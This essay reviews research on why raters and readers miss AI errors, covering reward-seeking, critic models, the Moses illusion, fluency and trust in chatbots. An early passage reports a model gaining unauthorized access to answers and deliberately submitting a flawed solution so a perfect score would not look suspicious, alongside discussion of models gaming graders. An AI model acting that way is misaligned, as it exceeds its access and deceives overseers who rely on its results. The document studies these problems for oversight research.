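A model can earn high rewards without any internal representation of a grader, just as filtering out the errors raters notice leaves the convincing ones behind. Højmark and colleagues use "reward-seeking" only for a model whose behavior changes with its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is closer to intent than selection is, but a model can seek a high score without aiming to make anyone believe something false. Their result also comes from unreleased snapshots, and the grader in the documents was automatic, so it isn't direct evidence about training on human ratings.

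One incident in Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos model comes closer to deception. The model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task, then handed in a worse solution, with errors it chose to be plausible, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

### Rewards that don't depend on looking right

A reward can come from a test instead of a person. If a program has to pass a full set of tests, or a proof has to pass a proof checker, a convincing mistake gets no more reward than an obvious one. Developers now do much of their reinforcement learning this way, which partly explains why models have become so good at mathematics and code.

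However, the test has to cover what the developer cares about. Wen and colleagues' experiment also used automatic tests to reward programs, but the two easiest tests let through many faulty ones, as a hurried rater might. A proof checker doesn't let through errors within a proof, but it doesn't check whether the theorem is the one somebody meant to prove. Training on automatic rewards can also make a model attend to its grader, as the late o3 snapshot shows.

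Rewarding a model only for its final answer doesn't train it to explain that answer well. When Wen and colleagues rewarded their reading-comprehension model only for choosing the right option, its arguments became less convincing and raters often chose "I'm not sure". Many requests, such as summarizing a meeting or explaining the causes of a war, also have no complete automatic test, so developers still need people's judgment or a model that imitates it.

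### Critic models

Another remedy is to help raters find errors. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to point out problems in code written by ChatGPT. CriticGPT quotes a line of the code and explains what is wrong with it.

The critic also learned from human ratings, so it could have learned to write convincing but false criticism. To reduce this risk, the researchers paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one. Raters then knew of at least one real bug in each program and could check whether a critique had found it.

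CriticGPT found many more of these inserted bugs than experienced programmers did, although the programmers typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. On bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases.

The most relevant result is that the critic helped people find errors that raters had missed. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called "flawless", most of which weren't code. When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Second reviewers who saw "flawless" answers without critiques found such problems only 6% of the time. This comparison slightly overstates the critic's benefit, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem.

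The critic also reported nonexistent bugs more often than people did. Longer critiques included more of the real problems but also more false alarms. People working with the critic made fewer false reports than the critic alone and wrote more thorough critiques than people without it.

McAleese and colleagues didn't retrain ChatGPT on the improved ratings, so they assumed rather than showed that a model trained with critics would make fewer errors. The inserted bugs also differed from the ones ChatGPT makes naturally, and the programs were short. If a critic consistently misses some kind of error, raters who rely on it may miss that kind too, and training will then favour errors that both miss.

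## Why readers accept a small error and reject a large one

When psychologists ask how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer "two", though most of them know that Noah took the animals in the Bible. The raters who approved wrong answers during RLHF often lacked the time or knowledge to check them. The people who answer "two" already know the relevant fact, but they still accept a false sentence if the wrong word is close enough to the right one.

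### Moses, Abraham and Nixon

Erickson and Mattson first described this effect, the Moses illusion, in 1981. They warned participants that some questions would contain errors and gave an example. About 80% still missed the error in the Moses question, then correctly answered a question about who took the animals, according to a psychologist's article in The Conversation.

Erickson and Mattson asked four questions of this kind, and participants who knew the relevant fact missed the error 52% of the time on average (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020, *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*). In another experiment, they replaced Moses with Adam, Abraham or Nixon. More people accepted names closer in meaning to Noah, and the illusion disappeared with Nixon. A Dutch experiment from 1990, listed in Büttner's thesis *Moses and the Ark* (2002), found the same pattern on a smaller scale. Readers missed 29%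 of errors when the wrong word was closely related to the right one and 16% when it was less closely related.

Lack of effort explains little of this. Speckmann and Unkelbach ran four multiple-choice experiments with 914 participants that always included "can't say" as an option. In the first, participants still answered 49% of the faulty questions as if nothing were wrong. In later experiments, participants could win money for correct answers and lose it for incorrect ones, but this reduced the illusion only slightly.

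### Matching a word by its features

Reder and Kusbit (1991) found that participants told to ignore errors in questions answered faster, and made fewer mistakes, than participants told to report them. This is evidence against one of the explanations they tested, that readers notice the error but politely answer the question they think the experimenter meant. If that were so, ignoring errors should take an extra step (summarized in Kamas, Reder and Ayers, 1996, *Partial matching in the Moses illusion*).

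Readers who miss an error don't seem to be skipping over the wrong word. Reder and Kusbit measured reading times word by word and found that people spent at least as long on a wrong word when they missed the error as when they caught it. Trouble recalling the right fact in time doesn't seem to explain the missed errors either. When participants studied the facts shortly beforehand, they answered more questions correctly and more quickly, but didn't catch more errors.

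Reder and Kusbit concluded that readers only partially compare a sentence with what they remember. The rest of the question brings the story of the Ark to mind, and readers accept a name if it shares enough features with that memory. Moses and Noah are both old men with beards in the Bible, and both appear in stories about water. Nixon has no such connection to the Ark, so readers notice the wrong name.

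Kamas and colleagues argue that memory has to work this way because people rarely meet the same information twice in exactly the same form. They cite the case of a man known as S., who remembered almost everything exactly as he had first seen or heard it. S. had trouble recognizing people because their expressions kept changing.

### Catching more errors or just objecting more

A reader who catches more errors may have become better at telling false sentences from true ones, or may just object more often. Signal detection theory separates the two by also counting false alarms, which are true sentences the reader objects to.

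Suppose a reader checks 100 false sentences and 100 true ones, and objects to 50 of the false ones and 5 of the true ones. After a request to be stricter, the same reader objects to 64 false sentences and 10 true ones. A standard measure of sensitivity, the ability to tell the two kinds apart, is

d′ = z(share of false sentences objected to) − z(share of true sentences objected to)

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(5%) is −1.64. Sensitivity is 1.64 both before the request (0 + 1.64) and after it (0.36 + 1.28). The reader catches 14 more errors only because the threshold for objecting has fallen. If the reader had objected to 64 false sentences and still only 5 true ones, sensitivity would have risen to 2.00.

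Kamas and colleagues used similar measures in five experiments, mostly with students. Participants answered normal questions and said "can't say" to faulty ones. In the table, each arrow points from the comparison condition to the one that was meant to help.

| What was meant to help | Errors caught | False alarms | Sensitivity | Threshold for objecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studying the fact beforehand with "NOAH" in capitals instead of "TWO" | 63% → 75% | 3% → 4% | No clear change | Possibly lower |
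| Only looking for errors, without answering the questions | 40% → 62% | 5% → 11% | No clear change | Lower |
| Capitals for the critical word in the question | 48% → 62% | 4% → 9% | Higher | Lower |
| The same, counting only facts the participant knew | 53% → 66% | 4% → 6% | Higher | Lower |
| First answering a question about what sets the wrong name apart | 47% → 59% | 4% → 3% | Higher | No clear change |

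Putting the word in capitals to draw attention to it made readers somewhat better at telling "MOSES" from "NOAH", but also more suspicious of any word in capitals. Even with the capitals, they answered about a quarter of the faulty questions as if nothing were wrong.

Earlier studies had suggested that emphasizing the wrong word helped readers much more. In a French experiment by Brédart and Modolo, also in Büttner's table, readers missed 34% of errors when the sentence emphasized another word and 9% when it began with something like "It was Moses who". Kamas and colleagues point out that this experiment had no matching true sentences, such as "It was Noah who". Readers might have objected to some of those too.

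In the last method in the table, participants answered a question such as "What sea did Moses part?" before the Ark question. Only this method improved sensitivity without a clear change in the threshold. Kamas and colleagues think that writing "Moses" in capitals makes everything about him more prominent, including what he shares with Noah, while a question about the Red Sea brings up only how the two differ.

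A font that is hard to read also makes people more careful, but it may make them worse at answering ordinary questions. Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, printed the Moses question in either a clear font or a faint script. Of the students who saw the clear font, 88% answered "two", compared with 53% of those who saw the script. But the share who correctly named Switzerland as the country famous for cuckoo clocks and pocket knives fell by the same amount. This experiment had only 32 participants, and in a second one with 60, the drop in correct answers was too small to be reliable.

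### Experts reading in their own field

If readers miss errors because their knowledge is weak or slow to come to mind, experts should catch nearly all the errors in their own field. Cantor and Marsh (2017) tested this in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*. Graduate students in biology and history answered questions from both fields and watched for errors. One question was about which US state the forty-niners were searching for oil in, when they were searching for gold.

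The students missed fewer errors in their own field and were less likely to repeat them later. But they still missed some, even when the researchers bolded and underlined them. For example, biology students tried to answer a question that said water has two helium atoms, instead of two hydrogen atoms, and asked how many oxygen atoms it has.

Experts are especially important for catching language-model errors because they know the subjects on which models are still likely to be wrong. A current model would hardly ever confuse Moses with Noah. It is more likely to get a detail of a minor treaty wrong, and most readers never knew the right answer, so they can't catch the error without looking it up. A historian of the period could catch it, but Cantor and Marsh's results suggest that the historian will sometimes miss it too.

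Readers miss many errors even when they are looking for them. In one study described in The Conversation, participants read stories and decided sentence by sentence whether each contained an error. They caught about 30% of the errors, although they knew enough to catch at least 70%. Participants repeated more of the errors on a later test when researchers tried to help by slowing down a recording of the stories, or by printing the critical information in red and telling readers to pay attention to it.

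A missed error can also displace the correct fact in a reader's memory for a while. In an unpublished experiment that Kamas and colleagues describe, people who had seen a question with the wrong name gave that name 14% of the time when asked directly a few minutes later, compared with 3% after seeing the correct name.

### Do readers silently correct the error?

On another view, readers don't miss errors so much as repair them. Huang and Staub (2021) review this idea in *Why do readers fail to notice word transpositions, omissions, and repetitions?* Readers know that writers make slips, so they work out the most likely message behind the words on the page:

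p(intended | printed) ∝ p(intended) × p(printed | intended)

The first factor on the right is how likely the writer was to intend a given meaning, and the second is how likely a slip was to turn that meaning into the printed words. A writer is more likely to write "Moses" for "Noah" by mistake than "Nixon", so this account also explains why readers accept "Moses" and reject "Nixon".

The best evidence comes from wording errors. Readers of "The mother gave the candle the daughter" often understand that the daughter received the candle, as if they had added a missing "to". They are much less likely to ignore the "to" in "The mother gave the daughter to the candle". This difference fits the fact that writers leave words out more often than they add them. Readers also make fewer of these corrections when many of the surrounding sentences are implausible.

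Huang and Staub find the account promising but see some difficulties. The questions in these experiments may have encouraged people to guess what the writer meant. And when readers fail to notice a repeated or missing word, their eye movements usually show no sign that they registered the error, which is odd if they see the error before correcting it.

Reder and Kusbit's results are evidence that readers don't deliberately correct errors of fact, but they don't rule out a correction too quick for readers to notice. The later memory errors are better evidence against a quick correction, because people who had mentally replaced "Moses" with "Noah" would have little reason to answer "Moses" a few minutes later.

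A small error in a model's text would be as harmless as a typing mistake if readers restored the right fact, but readers who accept the wrong one may repeat it.

### Fabricated answers from GPT-3.5

Unlike a Moses question, where the error is hidden in a detail the reader doesn't need for the answer, a chatbot's reply often has the error in the answer itself. *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people notice such errors.

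The researchers took 54 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, and had GPT-3.5 write three answers to each. One answer was true, and they checked it by hand. For the other two, they told the model it was playing a game and had to add either subtle or substantial fabrications while keeping the answer believable. Each of the 419 participants, all in the United States, saw 18 answers, six of each type, and rated them from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). About half also saw the warning "The responses may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts" with every answer.

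| | True answer | Minor fabrication | Major fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating, no warning | 3.98 | 3.29 | 2.56 |
| Average rating, with warning | 4.00 | 3.13 | 2.30 |
| Rated inaccurate, no warning | 9% | 25% | 48% |
| Rated inaccurate, with warning | 8% | 32% | 57% |

Without a warning, participants recognized only a quarter of the minor fabrications, were unsure about another quarter, and rated half accurate. They also rated more than a quarter of the major fabrications accurate. Still, minor fabrications scored well below true answers on average.

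The warning lowered ratings of both kinds of fabrication but did not significantly change ratings of true answers. With the warning, d′ calculated from the table's percentages rises from 0.70 to 0.93 for minor fabrications and from 1.32 to 1.59 for major ones. So the warning seems to have improved sensitivity and not just made people object more, perhaps because they thought harder about each answer. These d′ values combine all participants and questions, so they are only a rough check. Even with the warning, people failed to detect 68% of minor fabrications and were no less likely to "like" or share false answers.

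People would probably catch fewer errors in ordinary use than in this experiment, where two-thirds of the answers were false. Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh (2010) found in *Memory and the Moses illusion* that people notice more errors when errors are common.

### Was it the size of the error?

The minor fabrications differed from the major ones in style as well as in closeness to the truth, so style may help explain why people judged the minor ones more accurate. One question asked about the color of the Sun, and the true answer was white. In the minor fabrication, the Sun was "surprisingly" pale violet. In the major one, it was a brilliant neon green, supposedly a closely guarded secret of the world's space agencies, and a reader could reject that answer for its tone without knowing anything about the Sun.

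Participants' explanations suggest that this happened. When Nahar and colleagues asked them why they had judged answers false, 71% mentioned unverifiable claims. Fewer mentioned logical errors or a lack of common sense.

Napoleon's height is a better example of error size because the answers included numbers. The true answer gave about 1.69 meters, the minor fabrication 1.63 and the major one 2.18, so the errors were about 4% and 29%. But the minor fabrication also said Napoleon was notably short for his time, and it may have seemed believable because it repeated this popular myth rather than because it was only six centimeters off.

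A cleaner test changes only one word. Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025) did this with trivia questions in *Moses illusions, fast and slow*. They randomly assigned 200 people to see wrong words that were either closely or more loosely related to the correct ones. One group read about Moses taking the animals onto the Ark, and the other read about Goliath. In a question about Cinderella's glass slipper, the close wrong name was Snow White and the looser one was Pocahontas. Other people had rated the close versions as more similar to the original questions.

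With unlimited time, participants caught 30% of the close errors and 47% of the looser ones. When they had five seconds to answer while remembering a pattern of crosses, they caught 14% and 29%. The questions were in the same style, so closeness in meaning must have made the difference. But even with unlimited time, participants missed more than half of the looser errors, so a wrong word can go unnoticed even when it isn't a near match.

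Participants who missed an error still had some doubt. When answering quickly, they were 74% confident on average, compared with 89% when they correctly answered a normal question. This doubt was too weak to help much. In an earlier experiment by Beucler and colleagues, people answered each question quickly and then again with no time limit. They got 63% of the faulty questions wrong both times, corrected themselves on only 17%, and were right both times on 19%.

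People wrote these trivia questions, and closeness in meaning isn't quite the same as the size of an error in a date or a measurement. Together with Nahar and colleagues' results, the findings support the idea that readers are more likely to accept an error that is close to the correct answer, but they don't show how much of the difference between minor and major fabrications comes from size.

### Why a model's wrong words tend to be close

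A person could write a false sentence with any wrong word, but a model draws its words from the next-token distribution. In pretraining, it learns which words people use in which contexts, and words that appear in similar contexts usually stand for similar things. Many texts mention both Noah and Moses alongside God's commands and other Old Testament figures, but few mention Nixon in those contexts.

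When a model is unsure of a name, it spreads probability over names from the right period, place and kind of story. A reader comparing a name with memory checks for much the same features, so the wrong names a model is most likely to write are also the ones a reader is most likely to accept.

Suppose readers catch 30% of wrong names that are closely related to the right one and 47% of loosely related ones, as in Beucler and colleagues' experiment, and all of the unrelated ones. Suppose also that a faulty database and a language model each produce 1,000 wrong names. The database mixes up names at random, and its errors are split evenly among the three kinds. Of the model's errors, 900 are closely related, 95 are loosely related and 5 are unrelated. Readers would miss about 410 of the database's errors and 680 of the model's, even though they check both equally carefully.

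The same applies to words other than names. A model that picks the wrong drug for a condition is likely to pick one that doctors prescribe for a similar condition.

An answer that is close to correct for a model may not seem close to a reader. Readers can catch a sum with a wrong hundreds digit, or a miscount of the letters in a short word, because they can check these. They are much worse at catching a wrong name that fits the sentence, even when they know the right one.

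## How fluent wording hides inaccurate content

In April 2026 Sam Illingworth asked Claude to summarize a research paper he had written, and the model replied that the paper proved poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper describes poetry workshops with two community groups in Manchester and Bristol. It has nothing to do with memory and contains no such figure. The summary also gave the year as 2019 instead of 2018. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) recalls that the summary had the confident tone of an abstract, and writes that a number like 27% "makes a sentence feel checked".

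In the Moses experiments, readers compared a wrong word with something they remembered. Most readers of this summary would have had no such memory, only the wording. Good wording can also affect people who know the subject.

### An eloquent chatbot and a curt one

Researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands asked people to judge conversations with a chatbot that was either fluent or curt, and either accurate or inaccurate. The participants had passed a quiz on *The Lord of the Rings*, so they should have known enough to notice mistakes about it. According to Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, they rated a fluent but inaccurate chatbot as highly as a curt but accurate one.

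Accuracy may still have affected the ratings, since readers can value it and still rate an eloquent, wrong chatbot the same as a curt, correct one. In a made-up example, a chatbot that is both curt and wrong scores 3 out of 7, and good wording and correct content each add 1.5 points. The eloquent, wrong chatbot and the curt, correct one then both score 4.5, while a chatbot that is both eloquent and correct scores 6.

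Equal ratings also don't show that the errors went unnoticed. A reader may spot a mistake about a fictional character and forgive it because the conversation was pleasant and nothing depended on the answer.

### Fluency and adequacy

Machine translation researchers met this problem long before chatbots. Since the early 1990s they have judged translations on fluency, which is how well formed the text is in the reader's language, and adequacy, which is how much of the original meaning it keeps.

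*Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the Spanish sentence "Pisé letras y señales de muchos idiomas", which means "I stepped on letters and signs in many languages." The machine translation was "Write letters and signs of many languages." This reads reasonably well, but it turns a description of a walk into an instruction. Another sentence, about looking at a string instrument in a display case, became "Look at a bristle instrument in a showcase." Readers can tell from the odd word "bristle" that something has gone wrong, even though they can still guess what the object is.

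People who need a translation usually can't read the original, so they can judge whether the translation is fluent but not whether it is accurate. In October 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man because Facebook had translated "Good morning" as "Attack them". The translation was an ordinary phrase, so nothing in its wording suggested an error.

In *Fluency Over Adequacy*, Martindale and Carpuat (2018) measured how clumsy wording and wrong meaning each change people's trust. They showed 89 people in the United States five passages that supposedly came from one translation system. The first three and the fifth were good translations. For the fourth, 29 people saw another good translation, 28 saw a fluent one with the wrong meaning, and 32 saw a clumsy one that kept more of the meaning. Participants rated their trust, then saw a human translation of the same passage and rated their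 trust again.

The clumsy translation lowered average trust in the system from 3.50 to 2.31, though trust recovered as soon as the next good translation appeared. After the misleading translation, trust fell by only 0.21, which wasn't significantly different from the change in the group that saw only good translations. The researchers had expected the misleading translation to do the most damage. In an earlier experiment on recognizing faces, people had lost more trust in an automatic helper after accepting a wrong suggestion than after rejecting one. Average trust in the misleading passage itself barely changed after participants saw a human translation, going from 3.00 to 3.11.

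Martindale and Carpuat call this a pilot study, and it used only one passage for each kind of error. They checked that participants had understood the misleading translation, but not that participants had learned from the human version that it was wrong, so some may never have realized they had been misled. Distrusting the clumsy passage was also partly reasonable, because it was misunderstood by half of the people in that group who answered all the other comprehension questions correctly.

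### What museum visitors noticed

Xiao, Martindale, Carpuat and colleagues ran a larger follow-up with 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington, D.C. Visitors helped a fictional Spanish speaker find a lost item by reading messages about where she had been. They saw each message in Spanish with an English translation, judged the translation, and chose which of two pictures matched the Spanish. For the sentence about stepping on letters, the correct picture showed characters from many languages on a floor, and the incorrect one showed sticky notes on a wall. After each choice, visitors learned whether they were right.

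| Knowledge of Spanish | Visitors | Noticed clumsy wording | Noticed a wrong meaning | Choices when the meaning was misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | No | No | Less accurate |
| Some | 353 | Yes | No | Less accurate |
| High | 36 | Yes | Yes | No clear change |

"Noticed" here means the group gave faulty translations clearly lower ratings than correct ones. The top row is surprising because English speakers who read the clumsy sentences during the study's preparation could tell they were faulty. Visitors who knew no Spanish may have attributed the odd English to the original, or 63 people may have been too few to show a difference.

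Visitors with some Spanish, by far the largest group, noticed errors of wording and missed errors of meaning, as the 2018 result would predict. They had both sentences in front of them, so having the source didn't help people who couldn't read it well. Overall, the kind of error had no clear effect on how confident visitors were in their choice of picture.

The museum study also qualifies the 2018 finding. When a wrong meaning did no harm, visitors' willingness to use the translator again averaged 3.00 out of 5. It was 2.90 when the wrong meaning affected the choice of picture, and 2.81 after clumsy wording. These differences are small, but they suggest that an error of meaning does lower trust once people discover that it harmed them, which often doesn't happen outside an experiment.

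Xiao and colleagues concluded that visitors who didn't know the language often relied on faulty translations because they couldn't judge them, not because they were convinced the translations were right. A reader may accept a chatbot's account of an unfamiliar law for the same reason.

### Why easy reading can feel like truth

Psychologists use "processing fluency" to mean how easy a reader finds something to take in. Unlike the fluency of a translation, which is a quality of the text, it describes the reader's experience, but well-formed text is usually easier to take in.

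In 1999 Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colors that were easy or hard to read against a white background. People judged the hard-to-read statements true about as often as they would have by guessing, and the easy-to-read ones true more often. A common explanation is that familiar statements are easy to take in and often true, so people treat ease as a sign of truth even when it comes only from the color of the letters. The same effect worked in reverse when faint script made students more likely to catch the Moses error.

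Vidotto (2026), in *Plausibility, Persuasion, and Truth*, lists this "truth effect" as one reason readers trust what language models write. Applying the effect to chatbots is an inference, though, because Reber and Schwarz changed how the statements looked, while a chatbot's style also includes its grammar, vocabulary and tone. Their effect also concerns statements that people have to guess about, so it wouldn't apply to someone who has lived in Osorno and already knows where it is.

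### Ginger instead of chemotherapy

Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, tested very large errors, which readers might be expected to notice even when they are well worded. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes the experiment for Penn State, where Sundar works. The researchers told 477 participants that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one question from a prepared set and received false information, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer.

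Participants who got a highly conversational chatbot rated the false information as more credible than those who got a less conversational one. Liao and Sundar's explanation is that people are normally wary of machines because of a common belief that they lack intuition and a human touch, and a chatbot that talks like a person weakens that belief.

They also compared four ways of handling verification:

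- a small icon warning that the information might be wrong
- a button that participants had to click to check the answer before they could continue
- a button that they could click if they wanted to check it
- nothing at all

The icon alone didn't lower trust in the chatbot. Trust fell only among participants who clicked a button to check the answer, and they were also less likely to accept the false claims. When the button was optional, nearly half clicked it. People who already doubted the answer had more reason to click, which could explain some of the difference with the optional button. The required button avoids this problem.

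The icon did worse than the one-sentence warning that Nahar and colleagues put next to GPT-3.5's answers. That warning raised the share of fabrications that people recognized. It listed what might be wrong (people, places or facts), and participants saw it 18 times. An icon is easy to ignore, and many chatbots permanently display some such notice.

An optional fact-checking button also can't help people who never click it. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) reports an experiment with a warm chatbot in which some users always checked its answers and others never did. Warmth made users more likely to agree with wrong answers, and people kept relying on the chatbot even though they had fact-checking tools.

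The ginger result shows that style can make even a gross error more credible, but not that most people believed it, since a claim's rating also rises when readers move from "certainly false" to "probably false". Because every participant received false information, the experiment also can't show whether a conversational style makes people worse at telling true answers from false ones or more likely to believe any answer. What counts as a gross error also depends on the reader. Someone who knows how chemotherapy works will reject the claim at once, but someone who has read a lot about herbal remedies may have seen it before.

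Chatbots can persuade people of large falsehoods. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model instructed to argue for or against it. The models substantially raised or lowered belief in the theory, depending on which side they argued. Participants rated the models that promoted conspiracies as more informative. Models told to give only accurate information were much less effective at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to do so. The study isn't a test of wording, since earlier research suggests that models persuade mainly by giving a lot of relevant evidence, and it concerns deliberate deception rather than accidental errors.

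Friendly styles differ in their effects. Kellij and Kerstholt (2025), in *Judging interactions of a Chatbot*, found no significant effect of humanlike wording on trust among 606 participants. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, report that politeness made people less susceptible to hallucinations during a difficult quiz. Nobody has yet compared eloquent, chatty, warm, humanlike and polite chatbots all on the same set of errors. The evidence that fluent prose makes errors more credible is stronger than the evidence for any general effect of friendliness.

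### Long answers and the number of references

Readers also use length and references as signs of quality. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, describe how this happened among university researchers who knew that they were evaluating chatbots. Three evaluators judged anonymous answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and the French assistant Le Chat in three rounds:

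| Round | Questions | What evaluators filled in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 about real events, such as the 2024 Olympics | Scores from 1 to 5 on many separate criteria |
| 2 | 7 about everyday problems, such as a delayed bus | Scores from 1 to 5, with questions about clarity and satisfaction |
| 3 | 6 meant to mislead, some about things that don't exist | Yes or no to a list of possible errors, with comments |

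The evaluators tended to give higher scores to longer answers with more references, whether or not the references were relevant. One marked down a clear and complete answer because "the response is too brief". The evaluators rarely objected to irrelevant material and often treated it as a bonus.

When asked about passengers' rights when a bus is late, Gemini wrote 1,551 words and Le Chat wrote 386. Oliveira and colleagues thought the extra length didn't make Gemini's answer better, and that its many references gave an "illusion of validity" that the evaluators didn't always criticize. Le Chat's answer was also poor. It relied on rules for flights and gave the wrong number for the bus company.

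The third round included a question about changes to a nonexistent UNESCO charter on AI education. Gemini correctly pointed out that the charter doesn't exist, but then listed changes anyway, drawn from other UNESCO documents. None of the three evaluators reported a problem, although their form included a question specifically about errors. The correct opening may have made the rest of the answer seem trustworthy. Gemini also described a made-up summit in Brussels and supported its account with real, reputable sources on topics such a summit might have covered.

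The evaluators scored each answer on separate criteria but confused some of them, such as correctness with depth and relevance with consistency. When they judged the relevance of one answer about a travel schedule, one evaluator gave the lowest score, another the middle one and the third the highest. Oliveira and colleagues believe that the evaluators formed an overall impression of each answer and then filled in the form to match. If so, a well-written answer can earn a good score for correctness without anyone checking its facts.

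They also report that evaluators relied more on surface signs as the tasks became denser. This is the weakest part of the study, because the questions and forms also changed from round to round, so the team couldn't isolate the effect of density. There were only three evaluators, all members of the research team, and a copying mistake forced the team to drop its citation ratings from the first round. The team also never tested the effect directly by showing the same content at two different lengths. The study is most useful for its examples, which come from people with more experience and more reason to be careful than most users. The chatbots were versions from 2025, and current ones may be less likely to accept a charter that doesn't exist.

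Other researchers had already tested directly how the length of an explanation affects users' confidence.

### When good wording is a fair sign

Judging a text by its wording is reasonable because a person who can write a smooth paragraph about annealing nylon has usually spent years reading about polymers, and people who don't know a field tend to misuse its vocabulary. The habit also worked fairly well with older translation systems. In the output submitted to a 2016 competition, only 434 of 43,911 segments, about 1%, were fluent but misleading. Ratings of fluency and adequacy agreed so closely that the organizers used only adequacy the following year. Martindale and Carpuat suggest that the ratings may also have agreed because fluent wording raised the judges' adequacy scores.

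How much good wording says about accuracy depends on how often right and wrong answers are well written:

odds(right | well written) = odds(right) × p(well written | right) / p(well written | wrong)

Suppose two systems both give the right answer 80% of the time. The older system's wrong answers are often awkwardly worded, while the newer system's rarely are.

| | Older system | Newer system |
|---|---|---|
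| Right answers that are well written | 90% | 99% |
| Wrong answers that are well written | 30% | 99% |
| Chance that a well-written answer is right | 92% | 80% |
| Chance that a clumsy answer is right | 36% | 80% |

Good wording triples the odds that an answer from the older system is right, but it doesn't change the odds for the newer system, which is no less accurate. Readers who learned to trust good wording on the older system will now be 92% sure of well-worded answers that are right 80% of the time.

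A language model that lacks a fact can still write in the right style. Machine translation developed the same problem when neural networks replaced older methods in the 2010s. The new systems were consistently more fluent, but when they had too little training data, they sometimes produced smooth sentences unrelated to the original. Training language models on human approval can widen the gap between fluency and accuracy, because it rewards answers that raters find convincing, even if they are wrong.

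If the newer system's accuracy rises to 95%, a reader is right to be 95% sure of its well-written answers, based on the system's record. But the reader still can't tell from the wording which one answer in twenty is wrong. Illingworth now asks for the original source every time, which takes about two minutes.

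## Why people miss errors in work that is usually right

If a model is right 95% of the time, someone who checks every answer against its source will find nothing wrong in 19 checks out of 20. After enough checks like these, people tend to check less. Seeing the model's answer first can also lead them to accept errors they would not have made on their own.

### Answering with a model's help

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured how a model's help changes which errors people catch. They recruited 416 people online and used 3,957 questions. Three people answered each question without help, three more with one kind of help, and three more with another, for a total of 35,613 judgments.

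Many of the questions resembled the work of supervising an AI. Participants decided whether a household robot should carry out an instruction, whether an assistant's message was deceptive, or whether an AI agent's actions looked suspicious. Other questions covered cultural facts, logic puzzles, and when the law or medicine should treat groups differently. The researchers left out tasks that models already did well, so the models were right only about two-thirds of the time.

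Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the first kind of help by suggesting up to three answers, each with a short reason. The answers appeared in random order, and participants couldn't see which one was the model's top choice. Gemini 3 Flash gave the second kind by splitting the question into smaller ones and filling in the answers it was confident about. Participants could change these and had to answer the rest themselves.

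The researchers compared the most common answer in each group of three people with the answer the same model gave on its own. Each arrow in the table points from accuracy without help to accuracy with help.

| Kind of help | All questions | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet's suggested answers | 62.5% → 61.7% | 76% → 84% | 36.7% → 20.6% |
| Gemini's smaller questions | 62.5% → 64.5% | 78% → 89% | 36.2% → 21.8% |

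Overall accuracy barely changed with Sonnet's help because the gains and losses nearly canceled out. Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the questions, where participants gained 7.3 points, and wrong on 34.7%, where they lost 16.1:

0.653 × 7.3 − 0.347 × 16.1 = 4.8 − 5.6 = −0.8 points

Out of 1,000 questions, participants corrected about 127 of Sonnet's errors without help and 71 with it.

A more accurate model would make this loss harder to see. If the two effects stayed the same size and the model were right 95% of the time, its help would raise overall accuracy by about 6 points. Anyone looking only at that figure would conclude that the help worked, though people would still miss four out of five of the model's errors.

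People can miss the right answer even when it is on the screen. In the deception task, Sonnet sometimes preferred a wrong answer but also listed the right one. When participants then chose one of the listed answers, they picked the right one only 11% of the time. They couldn't see which answer Sonnet preferred, so either Sonnet's reasons persuaded them or the wrong answer was more plausible to begin with.

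In one case, an AI agent bought shares after receiving insider tips, then wrote a report to its manager. The correct label for the report was "not deceptive", because it disclosed the tips. All three people who worked alone chose this label. The three who had help read Sonnet's argument that the report "attempts to obscure the true basis for the trade", and all three called it deceptive, though they were less confident in their answer than the first group had been.

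Gemini filled in 96% of the smaller answers on the cultural questions, so participants had little to work out for themselves and mostly reviewed its work.

The people in each condition came from separate rounds of recruitment, and Shi and colleagues have no record of random assignment, so differences between the groups may explain part of the result. The effects also varied a lot by task. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on the questions about treating groups differently, while Sonnet's suggestions lowered it by 26 points on questions that called for a web search. Sonnet made those suggestions without web access, so many of them may simply have been bad.

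The lost corrections matter because people and models make different mistakes. Participants without help were less accurate overall than Gemini, but they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight question sets. Help that shows people where to look may preserve more of this independent judgment than help that proposes an answer. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work in which people relied on a model more appropriately when it gave them search results and evidence but no verdict.

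### Rare targets and reliable machines

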